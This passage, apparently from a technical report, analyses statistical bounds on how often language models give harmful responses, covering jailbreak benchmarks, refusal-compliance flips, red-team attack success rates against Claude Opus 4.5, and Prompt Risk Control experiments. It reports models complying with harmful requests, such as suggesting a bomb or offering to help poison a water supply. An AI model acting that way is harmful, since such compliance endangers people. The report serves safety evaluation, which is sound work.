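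At the opposite extreme, a developer can sample every response from a single user prompt. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) develop bounds for this case in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. They fix an input, sample many responses and score each one, so the only randomness comes from sampling the responses, and the scores are independent.

For pass/fail scores, they use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the largest value of the exceedance probability $p(x)$ at which seeing so few harmful responses would have probability at least δ. When none of K responses is harmful, the bound equals $1-\delta^{1/K}$. At 95% confidence, this is 0.29% for 1024 responses and 26% for ten. For graded scores, they apply DKW to the responses instead of to user prompts, which gives a bound that holds for every threshold at once. With 1024 responses, its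 margin is 3.8 percentage points. They also use the DKW band to bound the expected loss and the standard deviation of the score.

In one experiment, they tested a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Under greedy decoding, it appeared to have forgotten them. With sampled responses, the upper bound on the chance of revealing the answer was above 10% for 38% of the questions. This doesn't prove that the true chance is that high, but correct answers did appear among the samples. Greedy decoding also understated harm in their tests on requests for harmful content.

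These bounds apply to the second of the questions that Dunn and colleagues separate, which is what to expect from a new observation on a patient already in the database. If a developer computes a 95% bound for each of 100 user prompts, up to five of the bounds may be false on average. A Bonferroni correction can fix this. If each prompt gets 1024 responses and all are harmless, the developer can be 95% confident that all 100 exceedance probabilities are at most 0.74%. The corrected bounds still give no information about a user prompt outside the list. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only fixed inputs. The 100 requests in their harm tests come from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, not from a random sample of a product's traffic.

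A developer also cannot expect a useful bound that holds for each unseen user prompt separately. Lee and colleagues cite a proof that, when inputs practically never repeat and responses can be any real number, a distribution-free prediction interval that is valid for every input must be infinitely wide. For a harm score, the equivalent is an upper limit of 1, the highest possible score.

If the 100 user prompts are a random sample, the developer can make a claim about the population, but the claim must also account for the randomness in which user prompts were drawn. Suppose again that all 102,400 responses are harmless. By the bound on the maximum loss from the previous section, with K = 1024, at most 3.1% of user prompts have more than a 0.3% chance of a harmful response, with 95% confidence. Sampling more responses to the same 100 user prompts could never lower the 3.1% below 2.95%, because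 a random sample of 100 has a 5% chance of missing every user prompt in a group that makes up 2.95% of the population. The developer would need more user prompts to go lower.

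## How much harm varies between responses to the same user prompt

The single-sample, expected and maximum loss of a user prompt differ only if the model's responses to it differ, which never happens in population B. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have sampled enough responses to the same user prompts to show how much the responses of real models vary.

### Flips between refusal and compliance

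In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 user prompts that ask for something harmful, from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each user prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. A user prompt flips if its responses do not all get the same label.

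| Share of user prompts that flip | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Like the maximum loss, the flip rate can only grow with K, so the last column is higher partly because it covers 20 responses instead of five. The rate also depends on the labels, averaging 24.9% over all four models with three labels, 17.8% if a partial answer counts as compliance, and 11.4% if it counts as a refusal. Some kinds of user prompt flip far more than others. For 89% of the requests for copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, but this happened for none of the requests about self-harm, of which there were only 15.

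Full compliance alone shows more clearly where these models lie between populations A and B. Larsen's label counts imply that about 6% of all responses fully complied. If every user prompt had that same risk, 72% of them would produce at least one compliant response in 20. If some always led to compliance and the rest never did, the share would be 6%. The actual share was 13%, or 454 of the 3504 combinations of model and user prompt. That is close to population B, whereas GPT-2's toxicity looked more like population A. But the median risky user prompt led to compliance in only about half of its responses.

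A developer could report three different VaRs from the same 70,080 responses, depending on whether the loss is that of a single response, the average of 20, or the maximum of 20. If the 3504 combinations are treated as one population, with a loss of 1 for full compliance and 0 for everything else, the single-sample VaR at β = 0.925 is 0, because only 6% of responses comply. The VaR of the average is between 0.2 and 0.5, because about 9% of the combinations complied at least a fifth of the time. The VaR of the maximum is 1.

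### What temperature changes

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 increased the average flip rate in Larsen's data from 7.8% to 19.4%, but the rate of full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0. Larsen suggests that responses at this temperature may be less coherent and fail to engage with the request, which would not make the model safer in any useful sense.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* also found that temperature had little effect on the average failure rate. It used 90 user prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024 and sampled 100 responses to each at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The failure rates of GPT-4o, Gemma 3n and Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed. The rate for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose. However, the study counts gibberish as a failure, and 6.1%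 of that model's responses at temperature 0 were gibberish.

In some products, a bound on the mean might therefore still hold after the temperature changes. Bounds on the average or maximum of several responses are more likely to fail, because they depend on how the risk is spread across responses to each user prompt.

### Greedy decoding and noisy judges

Greedy decoding should eliminate flips, but 5–12% of Larsen's user prompts still flipped at temperature 0, partly because the text of the responses changed. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73% of user prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 18%. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 12–58% of greedy responses repeated exactly from run to run, and that the safety verdict changed in 1.0–4.3% of cases. Responses differ because the server processes user prompts in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order in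 which the hardware adds numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then diverges.

The judge also adds noise. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to 154 user prompts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled those responses inconsistently for 9 of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did so for 1 of 643. Larsen ran this judge at its default temperature of 1.0. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that when the judge is random, an estimated failure probability describes the whole evaluation pipeline, not the model alone. For two of the models, Larsen also had labels from a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B. Keeping only the responses on which both judges agreed lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the variation this removed may have been genuine, since judges tend to disagree about borderline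 responses.

### Ten thousand responses to each user prompt

A sample of 20 responses per user prompt will almost always miss a harmful response that occurs one time in a thousand. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1.0 to each of 313 harmful user prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They counted a response as harmful if an automatic judge scored it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

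| Model | Harmful greedy response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models can depend on the number of samples, K. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to fewer user prompts than Qwen 2.5 7B up to about 1,000 samples, and to more prompts beyond that.

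At this K, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of perfectly safe user prompts. The actual judge scored about three million Olmo responses and flagged none for 82% of the user prompts, so its error rate on Olmo's harmless text cannot be much above one in 50,000. If its error rate is similar on the other models' text, false alarms explain at most about 18 percentage points of the share of user prompts flagged for those models.

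Other scorers are much less reliable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes 50 harmful user prompts, each answered 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. A check for stock refusal phrases found at least one successful jailbreak for 100% of the prompts, while two other automatic scorers found one for 80% and 50%. Manual inspection found one for about 42%.

Angell and colleagues also measured how the wording of a request affects the chance of a harmful response. They had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 user prompts and estimated this chance for each version. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance for Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the riskiest paraphrase. Users would consider these the same question, but they count as separate user prompts in a guarantee, and a low exceedance probability for one gives little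 reassurance about the other.

### Curated requests and ordinary traffic

All these harm measurements use user prompts written or selected to test a model's safeguards. The models are mostly small and open, with GPT-4o the main exception, and Larsen warns that larger models may behave differently. Angell and colleagues come closest to ordinary use in a side experiment on flattery and made-up facts, but it has only 20 user prompts for each trait, all chosen to invite the behaviour. They say a future study of realistic, harmless-looking traffic would be valuable.

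The difference between the losses could be far smaller in such traffic. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's user prompts resemble Larsen's and the rest carry no risk. The chatbot would then fully comply at least once in 20 responses for only 0.13% of user prompts, and the VaR at β = 0.925 would be 0 for all three losses. The CVaR would be 0.008 for the single-sample and expected losses and 0.017 for the maximum of 20. This 0.009 gap is smaller than 0.011, the lowest CVaR that any distribution-free method can certify from 3500 user prompts.

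### How much of the variance comes from sampling

For accuracy tests, we can estimate how much of the variation comes from the items and how much from sampling. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) use a hierarchical model in which each question has its own probability of a correct answer, drawn from some distribution, and each answer is an independent coin flip with that probability. They sampled 50 answers per question from four models at a temperature of 0.7. They report standard errors rather than variance shares, but we can use the formula from the previous section to calculate the shares to within a few percentage points. The table gives the share of the variance of a single answer's score that comes from sampling, which would be 100% in population A and 0% in population B.

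| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 26% | 16% | 37% | 57% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52% | 41% | 38% | 46% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 41% | 32% | 30% | 42% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 65% | 40% | 72% | 76% |

Sampling accounts for less of the variance in accuracy in the 70B Llama model than in the 8B one on every benchmark, but these data can't show whether harm also varies less between a larger model's responses to the same prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas to resampling the same model with the same prompt. The share due to sampling evidently depends on what the scorer measures, so a developer would have to estimate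 it for harm directly.

The coin-flip assumption also fails for some models. With 50 independent answers to each of the 12,187 MMLU-Pro questions, the best and worst runs of Llama 3.1 8B should differ by about 1 percentage point, but they differed by 10.0. For the 70B model, the gap was 3.9 points, compared with 0.8 expected under independence. The gaps for Qwen and Ministral were 1.3 and 1.5 points, about what independence predicts. Something besides sampling must have differed between the Llama runs. A fault that affects a whole run affects all user prompts at once, so the losses in a calibration set collected in that run are not independent.

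### What system cards report

Developers publish harm rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) for Claude Opus 4.1 on single-turn requests that violate Anthropic's rules, up from 97.27% (± 0.43%) for Opus 4. The card also reports each rate separately with and without extended reasoning.

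If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, the margin for each model in each mode corresponds to between 2,750 and 2,790 independent responses. The evaluation could have used about 2,760 user prompts with one response each, or 276 user prompts with ten responses each, counted as if they were independent. In the second case, the true margin could be up to 3.2 times as wide. A reader cannot tell from the rate and its margin which design was used.

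A rate also applies to only one configuration of the product. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests compared with the bare model, so a rate measured for one does not carry over to the other.

Anthropic does publish results at several values of K for another kind of test. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, attackers of Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Because these attackers adapt, their attempts are not repeated responses to one user prompt. If the attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% of the time with a hundred. The actual figure for a hundred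 is far lower, which suggests that some targets are much harder than others.

### From single user prompts to deployment scale

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour nobody observes during development can become prominent once a model is in wide use. The average number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of responses, so it depends heavily on what counts as a failure. At the rates measured in the stress-testing study, Gemma 3n would produce 5,361 harmful responses per 100,000 and GPT-OSS-20B would produce 1,262, a ratio of about 4. Counting every failure to refuse raises the ratio to 11, and counting gibberish as well lowers it to 2.5. These numbers would apply to a real service only if its traffic looked like the 90 benchmark user prompts, each equally common.

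The riskiest user prompt that a service will ever receive is harder to predict, because the evaluation set probably does not contain it. Jones and colleagues use their straight-line forecast for this task. They approximate the largest exceedance probability $p(x)$ among $n$ future user prompts by the value that only one user prompt in $n$ exceeds, and they fit the line to double-logarithm scores:

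$$\psi(x)=-\ln\big(-\ln p(x)\big)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share of user prompts scoring above $\psi$ is a straight line, $a\psi+b$, once $\psi$ is large enough. Setting that share to $1/n$ gives the forecast:

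$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

The slope $a$ is negative, so the forecast rises with $n$.

Suppose that one user prompt in 100 has a $p(x)$ of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. When $n$ grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the exponent is divided by 1.5, from −6 to −4. Under the straight-line assumption, the exponent is divided by 1.5 again each time $n$ grows tenfold. One user prompt in 10,000 should then have a $p(x)$ of at least about 0.002, and one in 100,000 at least about 0.017.

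Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on Claude models with user prompts that another model wrote to elicit instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all evaluation and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the maximum about twice as often as the Gumbel method.

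Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities, so other wordings of the same instructions did not count. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 user prompts and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by 0.17 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the largest $p(x)$ would exceed one half. Jones and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 system prompts for harmless jobs, such as sales or medical assistance. They forecast how likely the riskiest prompt was to make the model choose a power-seeking or similar answer to a multiple-choice question, with an average error of 0.05.

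Angell and colleagues directly estimated the chance of any harmful response, rather than the chance of a specific sentence. They used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70% and found close agreement. This test is easier than predicting harm in a real deployment, because a random split puts paraphrases of nearly every request in both groups.

Because the forecast assumes a shape for the tail, it can miss risky user prompts that don't fit that shape. Suppose that one user prompt in 5,000 always gets a harmful response, for a reason unrelated to the others. An evaluation set of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none of these. If so, the line fitted to the ten highest scores doesn't account for them, although 100,000 deployed user prompts would include about 20. Jones and colleagues also didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour after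 launch, a weakness that the forecast shares with distribution-free bounds.

A distribution-free bound would allow for the hidden group, but it would be looser. From the same 1,000 user prompts, it gives 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of the population has a higher $p(x)$ than the largest in the set. For the riskiest user prompt in 100,000, its upper limit on $p(x)$ is 1, the highest possible value.

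## What the Prompt Risk Control experiments measured

Zollo and colleagues ran four experiments with Prompt Risk Control that mostly excluded the variation between responses measured by the studies in the previous section. In three experiments, the model could give only one response to each user prompt. In the fourth, it sampled ten responses to each prompt, and the loss depended on the best of them.

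The method takes a set of candidate system prompts and returns every candidate whose bound on the chosen risk measure is below α. The candidates may contain worked examples as well as instructions. The developer can then pick one of the returned prompts by another criterion, such as average helpfulness. If no candidate passes, the method returns an empty set, and the developer may have to improve the model.

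| Experiment | Model | Responses per user prompt | Loss | Risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot toxicity | Flan-T5-XXL | 1, not sampled | Highest of six toxicity scores | VaR at β = 0.925 |
| Toxicity on hostile requests | Flan-T5-XXL | 1, not sampled | Highest of six toxicity scores | Median |
| Code generation | CodeLlama 7B | 10, sampled | 0 if any program works, otherwise 1 | Mean |
| Medical summaries | Falcon 40B Instruct | 1, not sampled | 1 minus a similarity score | Gini coefficient |

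### The toxicity experiment

This report's opening example of a guarantee comes from the toxicity experiment. The user prompts come from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which contains varied requests that developers use to train chatbots. Zollo and colleagues drew 3500 of them at random and used Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model with 11.3 billion parameters, to answer them under 20 candidate system prompts. They required a VaR of at most α = 0.05 at β = 0.925, with δ = 0.05, and used the Berk–Jones bound. A separate reward model with 3 billion parameters estimated how helpful each response was.

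With a Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates, a system prompt passes if no more than about 190 to 220 of its 3500 responses score above 0.05. The exact number depends on how the Berk–Jones bound spreads its failure probability over the sorted list. The simpler DKW bound would allow 160. The system prompt with the best average reward failed, and its VaR on a held-out test set was above 0.05. The most helpful system prompt that passed had a VaR below 0.05 on the same test set.

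Detoxify gives each response six scores, for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks. The loss in this experiment is the highest of the six scores for a single response, not a maximum over several responses. This makes the guarantee stronger than six separate ones would be. If a developer certified each attribute separately at 92.5%, a different 7.5% of responses could fail on each, and only 55% would be certain to pass on all six. Certifying the highest score at 92.5% means that at least 92.5% of responses pass on every attribute.

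The conference version of the paper gives "Sexually Explicit" as an example attribute, but that attribute is not among the six in the longer preprint. Detoxify comes in several versions with different labels, so anyone repeating the experiment has to find out which version produced the losses.

The number of candidates to correct for is also not entirely clear. The appendix lists 50 system prompts that Zollo and colleagues experimented with, but the toxicity experiment uses 20. Correcting for 20 is right if they chose those prompts before looking at the calibration losses. If they used the losses to choose, the correction should cover all 50, which under DKW would move the bound only from the 3340th to the 3348th smallest loss.

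### One possible response per user prompt

Zollo and colleagues write in Appendix C.2 of the preprint, and again in the conference version, that they "do not sample from the next-token distribution." The chatbot, Flan-T5-XXL, therefore gave each user prompt one fixed response under each system prompt, apart from rounding effects.

With only one possible response to each prompt, the single-sample loss, the expected loss and the maximum loss are equal for every K, so the experiment can't show which of them a developer should use. It measured only the randomness in user prompts. The guarantee is that, for at least 92.5% of user prompts from this collection, the model's one response scores at most 0.05.

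This guarantee is unusually strong for a product that also uses greedy decoding. A user whose question is among the 92.5% can ask it a hundred times and get the same harmless response each time. Zollo and colleagues suggest in their ethics statement that future work could bound more extreme values of the VaR, which would raise the "proportion of the population with individual loss guarantees", although nobody would know which individuals these are. That description is correct when each user prompt has one response, but not when responses are sampled. In population A, the VaR limit holds, but no individual user has such a guarantee.

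The paper gives a limit for "92.5% of generations" in one place and for "92.5% of the population" in another. Both wordings are correct for the experiment Zollo and colleagues ran, because with one fixed response per user prompt, the share of generations equals the share of user prompts. The two shares can differ only when the model samples its responses. The first wording appears only in the preprint, in a hypothetical example about an organisation planning a chatbot. The conference version of that example uses an 80th percentile and a limit of 0.125 instead.

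### The roller coaster

Zollo and colleagues illustrate the result with a user who asks how to sabotage a roller coaster so that everyone dies. Under the system prompt with the best reward, the model suggested putting a bomb in it. This response was at the 92.5th percentile of the test losses for that system prompt, so about 7.5% of the responses were at least as toxic. Under the system prompt that Prompt Risk Control selected, the response at the same percentile explained that a honky tonk is a type of country music bar. The model refused to help with the roller coaster request under this system prompt.

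The example compares one unsampled response with another. It doesn't show how often either system prompt would lead to the bomb suggestion in a product that samples responses, and the rates could be similar. The two system prompts are close in meaning, and neither mentions refusing dangerous requests. The one with the best reward asks the chatbot to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the selected one asks it to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind.

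Suppose the model has two openings, a refusal and a set of instructions, and the refusal has probability 48% under the first system prompt and 52% under the second. Greedy decoding always gives the instructions under the first prompt and never under the second. If the scorer assigns 0.9 to the instructions and 0 to the refusal, the losses are 0.9 and 0. With sampling at a temperature of 1, the expected losses are 0.47 and 0.43, and users would hardly notice the difference.

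Greedy decoding can also hide a large improvement. If a better system prompt lowers the chance of sampling a response with instructions from 45% to 5%, the greedy response is a refusal under both prompts, and the loss is 0 for each. A developer may therefore choose a different system prompt when ranking by greedy loss than when ranking by sampled loss.

### Why the result does not carry over to sampling

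The greedy VaR can be lower or higher than the sampled VaR. In the model with two openings, suppose that 20% of user prompts have a 45% chance of a toxic response and the rest have none. No greedy response is toxic, but 9% of sampled responses are, which is more than the 7.5% that a VaR limit at β = 0.925 allows. If instead 10% of user prompts have a 60% chance, 10% of greedy responses are toxic and the system prompt fails, but it would pass under sampling because only 6% of sampled responses are toxic.

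In general, if a share $g$ of user prompts get a toxic greedy response in this model, then each of those has a chance of at least one half of a toxic sampled response, and each of the others has a chance of at most one half. The share $r$ of toxic responses under sampling therefore satisfies

$$\frac{g}{2}\;\le\;r\;\le\;\frac{1+g}{2}$$

For $g$ = 5%, the sampled share can be anywhere between 2.5% and 52.5%. A real model has thousands of possible next tokens at each step, and its greedy response can be rare among sampled ones, so even this range doesn't hold for it.

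The change may be much smaller in practice, since temperature had little effect on most models' average failure rates in the studies of repeated sampling. None of those studies tested Flan-T5-XXL on this collection, so the size of the change for this experiment is unknown.

### Calibrating at the deployment temperature

The only condition Zollo and colleagues place on randomness in the output is that calibration and deployment use the same temperature settings. This is enough to make the method valid for a product that samples its responses.

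Write $u$ for the random numbers that the software uses to sample a response, and $G_p(x,u)$ for the response to the user prompt $x$ under the system prompt $p$. The loss of the $i$-th calibration case is then

$$L_i=s\big(x_i,\;G_p(x_i,u_i)\big)$$

If the developer draws each $x_i$ independently from the deployment population and uses fresh random numbers $u_i$ for each case, the pairs $(x_i,u_i)$ are independent draws from the distribution that users will face. The losses are then independent draws from the deployment distribution of single-sample losses, which is all the bounds require. If half of a product's traffic runs at a temperature of 0.3 and half at 1.0, the developer can flip a coin to choose the temperature for each calibration case.

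Under this assumption, the framework applies to sampled responses with the single-sample loss, but the published toxicity result does not apply to a product that samples, because its calibration used no sampling. Repeating the calibration at a temperature of 0.8 would take the same number of responses, 3500 for each of 20 system prompts, or 70,000 in total. The resulting guarantee would cover 92.5% of generations. To cover the worst of ten responses to each user prompt, the developer would need 700,000 responses.

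Some developers use a model through a company's interface that doesn't let them set the temperature. They can still calibrate with whatever setting the company uses, because their users get the same setting.

### How fixed a greedy response is

Zollo and colleagues write that a temperature of zero usually corresponds to deterministic output, but they do not test this. The measurements in the previous section suggest that it is only approximately true, because batching on the server can change a greedy response. Zollo and colleagues generated their responses on four Nvidia A10 GPUs with text-generation-inference, server software that also batches requests.

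A second run of the toxicity experiment might therefore give slightly different losses. This alone doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because rounding noise can play the same role as the random numbers $u$. The guarantee does require the noise in calibration to resemble the noise in deployment. If a developer calibrates on a quiet server and deploys on a busy one, the batches will differ, and the responses may differ as a result.

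The effect on a guarantee should usually be small. The highest rate of changed verdicts in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* was 4.3%. If all of those changes went from harmless to harmful, a toxic share of 5% would rise to 9.3% and exceed a limit of 7.5%. Changes in both directions would mostly cancel, except for the maximum loss, where one harmful response among K is enough. A user who repeats a borderline question to a greedy system can still occasionally get a different answer.

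### The median on hostile requests

The second toxicity experiment covers the case where the deployed system receives worse requests than the calibration set contains. Zollo and colleagues had 40,000 scored cases from the Helpful and Harmless data and 38,961 unscored requests from Anthropic's Red Team data, which people wrote to elicit harmful responses. For one system prompt chosen in advance, they wanted to bound the median toxicity on the Red Team data without using any scores from it.

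Their algorithm first trains a classifier to tell the two collections apart. From the classifier it estimates, for each scored user prompt, how much more common such a prompt is among the hostile requests than in the ordinary data, and it puts an interval around this ratio. It then keeps each scored case with a probability proportional to the estimated ratio, so that the remaining cases resemble the hostile collection. It bounds the quantiles of the remaining losses in the usual way and finally corrects for the uncertainty in the ratios. If ε is the width of the widest interval, the correction lowers the certified share of losses below any threshold by

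$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.1, for example, the correction is 11 percentage points, so the bound on the median is the loss at about the 61st percentile, before any allowance for sampling error.

The algorithm requires a given user prompt to have the same distribution of losses in both collections. This is a safe assumption here because the toxicity score depends only on the response, and the model processes the same text the same way wherever it comes from. The assumption would also hold for a model that samples its responses, as long as the temperature stayed the same.

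| Bound from the ordinary data | Bound from the corrected data | Observed median on hostile requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00078 | 0.01541 | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound is too low. The corrected bound holds, but it is about 19 times the observed median. According to the preprint's appendix, the corrected bound holds with 90% probability, because the ratios and the quantiles each have a 5% chance of failure. Zollo and colleagues point out that a user of the method could still certify a median of at most 0.025.

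The median is a weak measure for this purpose because it doesn't limit how toxic the upper half of responses can be. The observed median on requests written to cause harm is only 0.00005 above a bound computed from ordinary requests, which suggests that any damage these requests do is among the more toxic responses. Detoxify may also miss some of the harm because it scores only the response, not the question before it. In one example from the appendix, a user asks for the best way to poison a large water supply and the model replies, "I can help with that. What kind of poisoning are you interested in?" The paper does not report a score for this reply, but the text contains no insult, obscenity or threat.

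### Code generation and the best of ten

The code experiment is the only one of the four in which the model's responses were sampled. Zollo and colleagues gave CodeLlama 7B short Python tasks from the public test set MBPP and generated ten programs for each task at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95. The loss, based on the metric pass@10, is 0 if at least one of the ten programs passes all the tests and 1 otherwise. They set aside ten tasks as possible worked examples, leaving 964. In each of 100 trials, they calibrated on a random 500 of these and compared the bound on the mean loss with the average loss on the rest.

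The experiment tested two bounds, Hoeffding and Hoeffding–Bentkus. For n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding bound adds 0.055 to the average calibration loss, whatever that average is. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound adds less when failures are rare, because pass/fail losses then vary less. If 10% of the calibration tasks fail, it adds only about 0.03. In the experiment, Hoeffding–Bentkus was tighter and lay close to the average loss on the tasks not used for calibration, both with no worked examples and with three.

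A developer can't turn this bound into a tight one for single programs. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that one sampled program fails on task $x$. The mean loss in the experiment is the average of $q(x)^{10}$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q^{10}\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[q]\;\le\;\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[q^{10}\big]\Big)^{1/10}$$

If 30% of tasks fail in all ten attempts, between 30% and 89% of individual programs fail. The figure is 30% if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 89% if every task has the same chance of failing. Populations B and A differ in the same way.

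To certify harm in the same way, a developer would use the maximum loss with K = 10, which is 1 if any of the ten responses is toxic. Zollo and colleagues did not run this version.

### Medical summaries and inequality

In the last experiment, Falcon 40B Instruct condensed each patient's question into a single short one that a doctor could read quickly. The questions came from the MeQSum dataset, and the loss was 1 minus ROUGE-L, a measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written one. Zollo and colleagues again did not sample from the next-token distribution.

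The experiments bounded the Gini coefficient of the loss, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every case has the same loss and approaches 1 if a few cases account for almost all of it. With 500 calibration points and a limit of α = 0.33, the system prompt with the best average ROUGE-L did not meet the limit. The best prompt that met it spread the loss more evenly but produced somewhat worse summaries on average.

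Without sampling, the Gini coefficient measures differences between user prompts, which is what matters to someone worried about unfair treatment. With one sampled response per user prompt, it would also include differences due to chance. A pass/fail loss with an overall rate $r$ has a Gini coefficient of $1-r$, so the coefficient for the single-sample loss is 0.98 in both populations A and B. For the expected loss, it is 0.98 in B but 0 in A, where every user prompt carries the same risk. By the convex-order argument, sampling noise cannot lower the coefficient, so a bound from single sampled responses would still be valid for the inequality between user prompts, though often far too high.

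A low Gini coefficient doesn't show that the summaries are good, since it is also low if everyone gets equally bad ones. Zollo and colleagues therefore choose the system prompt with the best average among those that pass. They also tried the method on two sets of news articles with LLaMA 2 7B, where ROUGE-L was only 0.15 to 0.20, so the losses were 0.80 to 0.85. The bounds, especially those on the tail, were too close to the maximum of 1 to be useful.

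### Another approach that did sample

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, used sampled responses to compare the toxicity of five open models. They took about 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with a toxicity above 0.8 and another 10,000 with a toxicity below 0.2. Each model continued every prompt ten times at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, giving about 200,000 responses per model. Perspective API scored each response on six attributes. Nitsure and colleagues converted each score to its rank among all the models' responses and combined the six ranks with a geometric mean, whereas Zollo and colleagues took the highest of six scores.

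The main test checks whether one model has a better tail average (CVaR) than another at every level β, which avoids picking a single level such as 92.5%. It ranks models but does not give an upper limit on any one model's harm, and its error rates are exact only in the limit of infinite sample size.

The ranking of the models depended on whether the scorer's input included the user prompt. For the toxic openings, MPT 30B ranked first of five and Llama 2 70B fourth when Perspective scored the response alone. When it scored the opening and the response together, Llama 2 70B ranked first and MPT 30B fourth. Detoxify also scored only the responses in the Prompt Risk Control experiments, so including the questions might have led to a different choice of system prompt.

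Nitsure and colleagues describe a model's score as random because of the choice of data and, for a model that samples, because of the model itself. They treated each response as a separate case, without averaging the ten responses to a user prompt or taking the worst of them. They therefore measured the single-sample loss, with every user prompt counted ten times. Pooling the responses causes no problem when estimating the distribution of that loss.

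The statistical tests use a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the scores at random. If it redraws individual responses, as the paper's algorithm specifies, it treats ten responses to one user prompt as ten independent cases. In a population like B, the resulting margins would be too narrow by a factor of about 3.2. The comparison would also rank two models equal if they behaved like populations A and B, even though the ten responses per user prompt could be used to tell them apart.

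## Calibrating a filter on the worst of several responses

Prompt Risk Control chooses a system prompt and then lets the model answer users without further checks. Conformal tail risk control, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, leaves the system prompt and model unchanged and filters the responses. The developer samples several responses to each user prompt, discards those that an automatic scorer rates as too harmful, and uses calibration data to set the scorer's threshold. The loss is the score of the worst remaining response. This is a form of the maximum loss, which none of the Prompt Risk Control experiments applied to harm.

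The method uses two scores for each response $y$. The human score $r(y)$ is the rating people give, and the guarantee applies to this score. The machine score $r_m(y)$ comes from a classifier, which can readily rate every response in deployment. The method requires no assumption about how well the two scores agree.

### Choosing the threshold

Calibration has four steps:

1. The developer samples N responses to each of n user prompts and removes poor or repetitive ones. The rest form the candidate set $C(x)$, and people rate all of them.
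2. For a threshold λ, the filter keeps the candidates whose machine score is below λ.
3. The loss of the user prompt is the highest human score among the kept candidates. If the filter keeps none, the product refuses to answer and the loss is 0.
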